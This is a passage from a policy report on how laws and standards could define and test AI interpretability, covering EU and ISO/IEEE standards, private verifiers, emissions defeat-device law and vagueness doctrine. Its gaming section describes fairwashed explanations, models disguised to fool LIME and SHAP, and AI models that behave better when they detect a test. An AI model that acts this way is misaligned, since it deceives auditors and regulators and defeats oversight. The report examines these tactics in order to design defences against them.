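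Part 3 became public in August, and the German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from DIN, Germany's standards institute. DIN's published contents list includes a clause on interpreting outputs, divided into support for the people who oversee the system and training material for them. Together these take up about a page, which is enough for a pass mark but probably not for a full test procedure with a panel, a sampling rule and a correction for guessing. The preceding clause, on testing for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), looks more promising because an assessor can measure this bias by counting the faulty outputs that overseers accept.

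The full drafts could still contain a number. DIN sells Part 3, from €105.20, to anyone who wants to check it.

### The ISO and IEEE documents

One of two international documents that deal directly with explanation is TS 6254, published in 2025 by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Like most of the laws already in force, this definition makes the property depend on the audience. The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term because the field uses "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently.

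TS 6254 describes methods, from disabling parts of a model to building one that people can read, and considerations for choosing among them, such as the audience's expertise. One section covers how to evaluate explanations. But the document is meant as guidance, and neither its scope nor its definitions include a minimum score. An auditor could use the document to decide what to test but would find no grounds in its scope or definitions for failing a model.

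IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, is more like a test. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users, accident investigators and certification agencies. For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works. At level 3, users can ask why the system just did something and get an immediate explanation, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

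IEEE 7001 defines levels that an assessor can check a system against, but it sets no overall pass mark. Whoever specifies the system chooses the level it should reach, though a legislature could make that choice instead and, for example, require level 3 for lending models. The levels mostly concern whether the system provides a certain kind of explanation, and the standard sets no score for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the system's actual reasons. An assessor who only tried out the explanation function might therefore pass a system that gave a plausible but wrong reason every time.

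Borrowing international definitions also carries the risk that they may not fit the law. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI, as a basis for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk differs from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286.

### Delays and shortcuts

CEN scheduled Part 1 of prEN 18229 to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025, but it went more than 15 months late. The listed publication date is now 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took about four months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers would have roughly two months to adapt before the rules for Annex III systems begin in December 2027.

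Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The usual working groups would make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and the drafters would address any comments in the next version.

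EN 18286 illustrates what could go wrong with this shortcut. Because the draft failed its enquiry, the drafters had to work through the 1,288 comments before the standard could pass. If enough countries had voted yes, the drafters might have left many of those comments for a second edition while the first was already giving providers a presumption of conformity.

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission would then take the agency's place as author. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any and preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which creates no presumption of conformity.

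### Private drafting, public law

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder blamed the stone aggregate under a Dublin youth centre for cracks in its floors and ceilings, and sued the supplier. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for aggregates. The Court held that it could do so because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the aggregate was fit for purpose under the contract. A bank could therefore still sue the supplier of a scoring model that complied with every standard cited in the Journal.

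In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled against it, finding an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. At a hearing in March 2026, a Commission official said the case law means that standards should be public, free and accessible, according to notes published by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee.

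The Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts, because they have no legal effect until the Commission cites them. People may therefore have to pay to read a harmonised standard while they can still influence it, although they can read it for free once it binds the authorities.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. Six months earlier, the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. The Ombudsman asked the Commission how this was consistent with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had relied on the Commission's close monitoring of the process. The Commission replied that it monitors the work and is responsible for the final assessment, but cannot interfere in the technical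 content.

Much of the dispute was about who writes the standards. The standards bodies' internal platform lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer, and the Commission said it had no record of the experts' employers either. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

The available counts of JTC 21's members conflict. Euronews (2025) reported the campaign group's finding that 78 of 143 members, or 55%, came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered that survey. If 74 respondents, the smallest possible majority, belonged to those groups and all non-respondents worked for companies,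 the groups would make up 38% of eligible participants. The categories may also overlap, since a consultant might describe themselves as independent.

The number of participants from each group doesn't show who has influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. Small firms and campaigners do have some influence. An association of small businesses led the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the EU pays the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds. The Commission reasonably argues that standards need people who know how companies build AI systems, but that expertise is less relevant to deciding how much a refused applicant deserves to know. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

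The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and subjects their work to meaningful review. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness. In an April letter, the Ombudsman had noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

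If a JTC 21 interpretability standard required a kappa of 0.6 in a prediction test, a refused applicant might want those records to find out whether the experts had evidence for that figure or chose it because most companies' products could reach it. Unlike an American agency, JTC 21 would not have to explain the figure in public.

By early October the Commission had proposed a new regulation on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software among the problems that prompted it. Adach also describes new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. The Commission also wants to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European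 Parliament and Council still have to agree to the proposal.

### Fixed editions and automatic updates in the United States

American law often adopts a private standard by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The drafter has to decide whether the law means a specific edition or whichever one is current. Under the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, a federal regulation may incorporate only the edition the Office has approved, and a later revision has no legal force until the issuing agency adopts it.

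A statute that cites a fixed edition of a standard is predictable but can go out of date. Adopting updates automatically avoids that, but it lets a private committee change the law, sometimes by accident. In February 2026, according to ETUC's newsletter, Part 2 of prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness, but it now covers transparency. A statute that had required compliance with "prEN 18229-2, as updated" would have switched to a different subject without a legislative vote.

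For toys, Congress combined private drafting with agency review. In 2008 it made a private safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version takes effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the agency decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. A similar rule would suit a test of AI explanations if the agency had staff who could judge a new metric within 90 days.

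The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme that let coal producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a public commission. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecoms subsidy in which a private company calculates the sums needed, because the FCC makes the final decision.

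US courts considered how much control an agency needs over privately written rules in a dispute over horse racing. A 2020 statute let a private authority write safety rules for the sport, and the Federal Trade Commission had to approve any that were consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with them. A federal appeals court held this unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the agency power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. The European Commission's role in AI standards resembles the Federal Trade Commission's before the amendment, since it can accept or reject a text but not rewrite it. The European arrangement is easier to defend because providers do not have to use the standards.

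A federal statute that banned any model a private verifier had failed, under the verifier's own test and without agency review, would be at serious risk of being struck down. The FRONTIER Act is safer because a public official approves each verifier's methods, and SB 813 is too, because it doesn't require companies to use a verifier. Some state constitutions are stricter. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for boll weevil eradication. Under the court's test, judges consider whether the private body has a financial interest that conflicts with its public role, which could count against a verifier whose clients are the companies it assesses.

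### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Both of those American texts let applicants propose their own metrics. The lender that approves 90% of applicants has loan officers who predict 93% of its model's decisions, for a kappa of 0.61. A verifier that requires 90% correct predictions would pass the model, but one that requires a kappa of 0.8 would fail it. Both verifiers can honestly defend their tests in a licence application, but the lender will hire the first, and the second will lose business until it changes its metric.

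A developer that can try several verifiers may get a bad model passed by chance, even if all the verifiers are equally strict. If each of five verifiers has an independent 10% chance of passing a bad model by mistake, a developer that tries them all has a 41% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵). A rule requiring every report to go to the regulator, including unfavourable ones, would reveal when a developer had tried several verifiers.

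Supporters of private verification reply that licensing removes the incentive to be lenient. A verifier that is too generous risks losing its licence and therefore all its clients, a greater loss than any one developer could make up for. The regulator can also reject a weak metric at the start. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the regulator being able to recognise leniency.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, suggests that licensing auditors is not enough to keep them honest. Industrial plants there chose and paid the state-licensed auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the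 measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A regulator could copy all of this for lending models by setting a common minimum test, assigning verifiers by lot and repeating one assessment in ten with a fresh panel of loan officers. For catastrophic risk there is no second measurement to take, because a verifier that underestimates a one-in-a-thousand danger will usually look right for years. Very few firms may be able to assess a frontier model. A regulator that has licensed only two will hesitate to revoke either licence, since the remaining firm might not be able to take on the other's clients.

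## How could a developer pass the test without having the property?

If the definition leaves a gap, even a strict and independent verifier may have to certify a model that nobody understands. West Virginia's insurers can raise a policy's readability score by adding semicolons, and an AI developer has more ways to pass a test without meeting its purpose. The table shows how a lender could exploit five parts of a definition.

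| Part of the definition | What the lender does | Why the lender passes |
|---|---|---|
| Object covered | Submits a five-question decision tree in which one question asks for a "risk grade" from a neural network | Anyone can follow the tree |
| Explanation | Gives refused applicants reasons that leave out the factor that decided their cases | The reasons are consistent with the decisions |
| Specification | Proves that the model's estimate of default risk is always between 0% and 100% | The proof is valid |
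| Comparison | Trains the interpretable rival on too little data | The black box is clearly more accurate than the rival |
| Test conditions | Uses a model that behaves better when somebody is testing it | The test results are genuine |

A statute can deal with the hidden risk grade by defining the object as everything between the application and the answer that affects the decision. The lender would then have to submit the neural network too.

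The proof about default risk is worthless because it holds for any network whose last step forces the output into that range. A robustness proof can also be worthless. A model that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust, since no change to an application alters the answer. The regulator therefore has to write the specification itself and require a minimum accuracy alongside the proof.

A weak comparison model is harder to spot. Under Rudin's rule with a permitted gap of 0.01 in AUROC, a black box that scores 0.850 is illegal if a simple model scores 0.842. Suppose the lender trains the simple model on only a tenth of its records and gets 0.820. The gap is now 0.030, so the black box is legal. Fraud law would not help much, because every number in the lender's report is correct. An assessor could retrain the simple model on all the records, or an agency could set one benchmark for the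 whole industry so that lenders could not choose their own comparison models.

### Explanations made to order

Researchers have demonstrated gaming most clearly for explanations. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can make an unfair model look fair without changing it. The researchers trained one opaque model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and another on Florida records to predict who would reoffend. They defined unfairness as the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share who received a particular prediction.

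The researchers then imagined that some people had sued and wanted one explanation for all the model's decisions about them. A program searched for short lists of rules that matched those decisions but treated the two groups more equally. Among the people suing, the income model had an unfairness of 0.13, while the best list had an unfairness of 0.058 and matched 90.8% of the model's decisions. For reoffending, the best list cut unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 but matched only 74.8% of decisions. If a statute required explanations to match at least 90% of decisions, a company could present the misleading income rules and truthfully say that they met the standard.

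Explaining one decision at a time made deception even easier. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose similar peers it had treated unequally. For every woman, the program found rules that gave the same answer as the model but showed no unfairness among similar people. The rights to explanation in the AI Act and the GDPR also cover one person's decision at a time, so a dishonest company would face this easier task.

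In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues disguised the model instead. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by repeatedly altering the details of a case and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real one, so the researchers could build classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but gave harmless answers to the artificial ones. The table shows how often the simplest disguise moved race or gender out of first place in the list of reasons.

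| Data | What decided the real cases | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP scored highest for Article 86 in the expert ratings, so a high rating is little protection against a developer who sets out to mislead. Changing the methods' settings did not help much either.

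But classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the real decisions, which a lender might find expensive. An auditor who ignored the explanations and counted real decisions by race or gender would have noticed the discrimination at once.

### Can auditors detect manipulation?

An auditor may not be able to expose misleading rules by trying them on new people. In the 2019 fairwashing experiment, such rules fitted the people who had sued slightly better than they fitted others, a gap that this test might detect. However, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that manipulated explanations can also work for people outside the original group, and can even transfer to other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

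They proposed measuring the risk instead, by finding how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. This would be useful to a court because, if rules that agree with a lender's model 90% of the time range from nearly fair to very unfair, the one list the lender chose to present proves very little about whether the model is fair.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to state what would have changed a decision. This leaves a company a similar choice, because several such statements can be true of the same refusal. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a company can pick one that avoids mentioning sensitive attributes.

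If a company explains its black box with a simpler model, an auditor can check whether the simpler model is much less accurate for some groups than for others. A large difference can suggest fairwashing, but honest approximations also fit some groups better than others. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* accepts that fairwashing "cannot be completely eliminated in general".

Newer defences have not solved the problem. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on LIME and SHAP. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that alter the dataset they give an auditor so that their model appears to meet a fairness metric, and tries statistical tests to detect them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) still describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

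Recent AI models often recognise that they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This undermines any definition based only on behaviour, because good behaviour in a test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way in both.

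### Defeat devices in cars

For decades, emissions law has dealt with products that behave differently when tested. The US regulation for cars prohibits a "defeat device". It defines an auxiliary emission control device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" in order to change how part of the emission controls works. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. Exceptions apply if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the vehicle needs the device to protect it against damage or accident, if the device does only what is needed to start the engine, and for some emergency vehicles.

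Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016), in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, found the EU's definition nearly identical to the U.S. one. Neither definition lists forbidden techniques, so both can cover software that nobody had foreseen when legislators wrote them.

Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars turned their emission controls fully on only during the test. They met the limit in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The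 company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

Volkswagen admitted using defeat devices in its smaller American diesels but defended similar software in Europe. Its representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law did not forbid a car from recognising a test. They also argued that the "emission control system" did not include exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back through the engine and was the main way the European cars limited nitrogen oxides. Muncrief and colleagues pointed out that, if Volkswagen had been right, the EU ban on defeat devices would not have applied to exhaust gas recirculation. The lender with the uncertified risk grade relies on the same kind of argument about what the rule covers.

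The EU Court of Justice rejected that reading in 2020. It also held that a device that improves emissions during approval tests is a defeat device even if it occasionally improves them in normal use, according to the law firm Sidley (2021).

In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Volkswagen van whose exhaust controls, after a 2017 software update, worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The dealer argued that every maker of diesels in that category used such a "temperature window" and that the German authority had allowed it. The Court held that normal use means real driving conditions in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C are ordinary, so the software was a defeat device.

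The Court then read the exception for engine protection very strictly. A manufacturer must show an immediate risk of engine damage that would create a specific hazard while driving. Ordinary clogging and ageing do not count. The manufacturer must also show that no other technical solution was available at the time of approval, and cost alone is no excuse. A device that operates for most of the year under normal conditions can never qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

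An English court has since read the same definition differently. In July 2026, the High Court ruled in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, a case brought by about 1.6 million people against a group of carmakers. It held that a defeat device must sense the test and must be intended to make the controls work differently when it does. Proving that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. The court rejected most of the allegations about the sample vehicles. Under a broader reading, it would have found more defeat devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed.

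The judge refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The claimants' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

### Drafting remedies and their costs

An AI statute could adapt the defeat-device rule by refusing certification to any system that performs materially worse in ordinary use than in the test. That difference should be enough for refusal, and intent should affect only the penalty. Volkswagen wrote software to detect the test, but a neural network may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. If the law followed the English reading, the developer could argue that it never intended the difference.

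A clause based on effects will also cover innocent differences between test results and performance in use. A chatbot might do worse in use because customers ask about events that happened after the test. The statute therefore needs exceptions, and the developer should have to prove that one applies, as even the English court required of the carmakers.

Deciding who must prove the difference is harder. The High Court put that burden on the car owners. It said they would usually need test data, but it found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one engine setting. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices*, by contrast, the maker of a heavy vehicle under investigation must show that its design does not make the emission controls less effective in normal use. The American rule seems fairer for a certificate that the developer has requested, since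 the developer has the model and the data.

It is harder to prepare a model for a test that hasn't been disclosed. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers that its extra testing might use any driving conditions reasonably expected in normal use, and that this could add time and mileage (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Chris Grundler, an EPA official, refused to describe the tests, saying that manufacturers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America.

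A regulator can keep test questions secret without making the law secret if it publishes the property being tested, the range of conditions and the pass mark. But the questions are hard to keep secret. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can read each question as it arrives, so the assessor has to write new ones every time or test a copy that the developer cannot observe. A developer that fails should also be able to see the questions afterwards and challenge them, which means they can't be reused. Secrecy also achieves little if the model can recognize an unfamiliar question as part of a test.

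Evidence from ordinary use avoids that last problem. Researchers at West Virginia University first uncovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, as Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press. For a lender, the equivalent would be a random sample of last month's decisions. The assessor must draw the sample from the complete records, because a lender that chose the cases could choose flattering ones. This gives the assessor access to customers' financial details. A new model also has no real decisions to sample, so the method is better suited to renewing a certificate than to granting the first one.

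Several independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, which is part of the reasoning behind Seth and Sankarapu's three-part protocol. Suppose a disguised model that lacks the property has a 30% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of passing all three. If they share the same data and code, so that a disguised model that passes one passes them all, the chance remains 30%. Requiring three tests also makes honest developers fail more often. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each of three independent tests has about an 86% chance of passing all three, so about one good model in seven would fail and need a second attempt.

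Retesting matters because a developer can change a model after certification. The van in *GSMB Invest* received its unlawful software six years after the sale. The German authority had reviewed and accepted that update, so retesting helps only if the reviewer applies the right standard.

Full retests after every update would be burdensome for AI products that change every few weeks. If a prediction test takes 20 loan officers two hours each, a lender that updates its model every fortnight would need over 1,000 staff hours a year. A statute could instead require a quick automated check after each update and a full test once a year, or sooner if the automated results changed by more than a stated amount. The check should compare each update with the certified version, not the previous update. Otherwise a developer could make a large change in many small steps without triggering an early full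 test.

A duty of candour requires the developer to volunteer information that an assessor would not know to ask for. American carmakers must list every auxiliary emission control device when they apply for approval, and justify each one that makes the controls less effective. Muncrief and colleagues found no comparable procedure in the EU rules of the time. The American duty gave regulators a simpler case to prove. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over its larger diesels, the company at first denied that the software was a defeat device but admitted failing to declare it.

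The duty did not stop the cheating, which had continued since the 2009 model year. It also cannot make a developer disclose something it doesn't know, such as a difference in behaviour that emerged in training. An AI statute should therefore name records the developer certainly has, including every component that influences a decision, every assessment the model failed, every interpretable alternative the developer trained, and any results suggesting that the model behaves differently in tests. Developers would object that these records contain trade secrets, so the regulator would need to keep them confidential. The rule might also discourage developers from looking for unfavourable results, unless the statute requires them to run certain checks and keep what they find.

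## Could courts and auditors apply the words?

A definition that resists gaming can still fail if a judge finds it too unclear to enforce or an auditor has no sound basis for an opinion. The judge will consider whether the wording gave people enough warning and kept officials within limits, while the auditor needs to know whether another auditor testing the same model would reach the same answer. The word "interpretable" would probably satisfy a judge more easily than an auditor.

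### The vagueness test in American courts

American courts can strike down a law so vague that it denies people due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a law must give an ordinary person a "reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited". It must also give those who enforce it explicit standards, so that they cannot apply it arbitrarily. A ban on uninterpretable models could fail the second requirement even if developers roughly understood it, because an official could refuse one lender's neural network and approve a rival's.

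Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. Courts also accept more vagueness when penalties are civil rather than criminal, and a requirement that the offender knew what they were doing can make up for some of it. They are strictest with laws that restrict free speech or another constitutional right.

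These factors led to opposite conclusions about two sections of one Arkansas law in Judge Timothy Brooks's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Section 1502 of Act 901 barred social media platforms from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they knew, or should have known, caused a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Brooks applied the strict test because the law restricted speech and allowed criminal penalties. He found the forbidden results clear enough, but the section set no standard of conduct that a platform could follow, because liability depended on how some unspecified user would react. Section 1503 applied to platforms that "knowingly and willfully" connected a child with content promoting suicide. Brooks thought this section clear enough but blocked it on free speech grounds.

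He compared section 1502 to a Cincinnati ordinance against groups who behaved in an "annoying" way on the pavement, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1971. Conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others. "Interpretable" has the same weakness, since a model that a statistician can follow may baffle a loan officer. Naming the audience removes much of this weakness. Adding "knowingly" would help less, because a developer cannot know that its model fails a requirement when nobody has settled what the requirement means. An intent requirement works better for a factual wrong, such as knowingly certifying a false test result.

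### Recent challenges to AI and algorithm laws

YouTube recently challenged the word "verified" in California's SB 976, arguing that it could refer to many different procedures. The law sets a default limit of one hour a day on children's use of personalised feeds "unless modified by the verified parent", and does not define "verified". The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), found the argument unlikely to succeed. It relied on the definition of "verify" in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which includes "to prove to be true", and concluded that companies had notice that they must confirm that a person is the child's parent.

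This is of limited help to someone drafting an AI law. "Verified parent" contains a claim that is true or false, that this adult is this child's parent, whereas "verified model" contains no such claim and a dictionary cannot supply one. "Verified to refuse requests for help with biological weapons" would be closer to the California phrase. The court also accepted that a law can require verification without prescribing a procedure. If a judge took the same view of an AI statute, the word would be upheld, but developers could still choose the cheapest kind of verification.

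xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost a similar argument in March 2026. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is not exhaustive. Judge Jesus Bernal replied that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He also observed that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" in its own complaint, as JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* reports.

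The judge left one real uncertainty open, which was whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from somebody else. xAI had not said that it operated any, so he considered the question too abstract to decide. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the ruling on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

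A developer that publishes interpretability research would risk the same reply about its own use of "interpretable". It would have a better answer than xAI, because researchers use the word in several incompatible senses, and the developer could show the judge papers by its own staff that disagree about what it means.

Defining a term does not prevent a challenge either. In April 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, alleging that the Act does not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", although it defines both. xAI also argued that vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Mealey's, in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side, according to the law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit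 Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

A challenge to a Hawaii election law succeeded in January 2026. The law made it an offence to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, reports that the judge called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and that offenders could have gone to prison. The court struck it down even though it required recklessness. Like Arkansas's section 1502, the law restricted speech and made liability depend on how other people might react.

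So it matters whether a court treats an AI model's output as speech, and judges disagree even about recommendation algorithms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the personalised feeds of YouTube, Meta and TikTok probably express nothing because they only reflect users' interests, but Brooks treated YouTube's recommendations as protected editorial judgement. In a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's replies as speech at that early stage of the case. A rule about lending models would probably face the lenient version of the vagueness test, but anyone drafting a rule for chatbots should prepare for the strict version.

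### Who settles the meaning, and when?

An agency can clarify a vague term, but it has to do so before the conduct it wants to punish. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the programmes aired. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's $25,000 fine because the rule's text had not given fair warning of that reading. If an agency announced in June that "interpretable" requires a kappa of 0.6 in a prediction test, it could probably apply that figure to models in use from then on, but it could not safely fine a lender for a model used only in March.

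*Loper Bright* adds another risk, because a federal court may reject the agency's reading. If the statute also lets rejected applicants sue, a lender might follow the agency's guidance exactly and still lose because the court reads the word more strictly. US credit discrimination law already protects lenders who relied in good faith on an official interpretation, even if a court later rejects it. An AI statute could include the same protection.

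The decision may also entitle companies to less warning about what a law requires. The hotel group Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had never explained which security practices were "unfair". In 2015 an appeals court ruled that because it was interpreting the statute itself, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute could mean, not of the agency's interpretation. Courts now interpret more federal statutes without deferring to an agency, so the same limit could apply to more companies.

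In the EU, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects, especially if they impose burdens. It resembles the American doctrine, but EU judges usually interpret an unclear term and seldom strike it down. The Russian oil company Rosneft argued that EU sanctions were too unclear to support criminal penalties. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a member state could impose such penalties even before the Court had clarified the terms, because general words can acquire their meaning gradually through case law. The European Court of Human Rights expects people in business to take particular care and to get legal advice if necessary.

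Courts are therefore unlikely to strike down the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" as too vague, even though a provider that breaches the requirement can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But companies may have to wait years for an authoritative interpretation of such wording, as happened in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### Two phrases before a judge

Suppose a state fines any lender up to $10,000 for using a scoring model that is not "interpretable", and the statute doesn't explain the term further. A judge would start with the dictionary, which defines the word as capable of being explained or understood. Under that definition, a decision tree with seven endpoints clearly complies, and a neural network that comes with no explanation clearly does not. Because this is an economic rule with a civil penalty, those clear cases would probably be enough for the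 statute to survive a challenge to it as a whole.

A lender could still contest its own fine. If its model adds up 40 curves, a statistician can read it but most loan officers cannot. The statute does not specify which reader must be able to understand the model, so the lender had little warning of which one the state would choose. If the state had also approved a competitor's similar model, the lender could argue that enforcement was arbitrary.

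Now suppose the statute requires "a model whose decisions a panel of 20 loan officers can predict, after two hours of study, with a kappa of at least 0.6". A lender can run this test before using the model, and an official has little discretion over the result. The lender might complain that 0.6 is arbitrary, but that is a different objection and usually a weak one, because American courts uphold most economic rules that have any rational basis. The table gives the likely results if the legislature changes the penalty or the kind of model.

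| Setting | "Interpretable" alone | The panel test |
|---|---|---|
| Lending model, civil fine | Probably valid, but weak in borderline cases | Valid |
| Lending model, civil fine, agency rule issued in advance | Valid, with disputes over whether the rule fits the statute | Valid |
| Lending model, prison for any breach | At serious risk | Probably valid |
| Chatbot, if its output counts as speech | At serious risk | Clear enough, but open to a free speech challenge |

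### What auditors need from a definition

ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, allows auditors from the accounting profession to give an opinion on a claim only if there are "suitable criteria" for judging it. Suitable criteria must have five characteristics, and "interpretable" by itself lacks most of them.

| Criteria must be | Meaning | "Interpretable" alone | The panel test |
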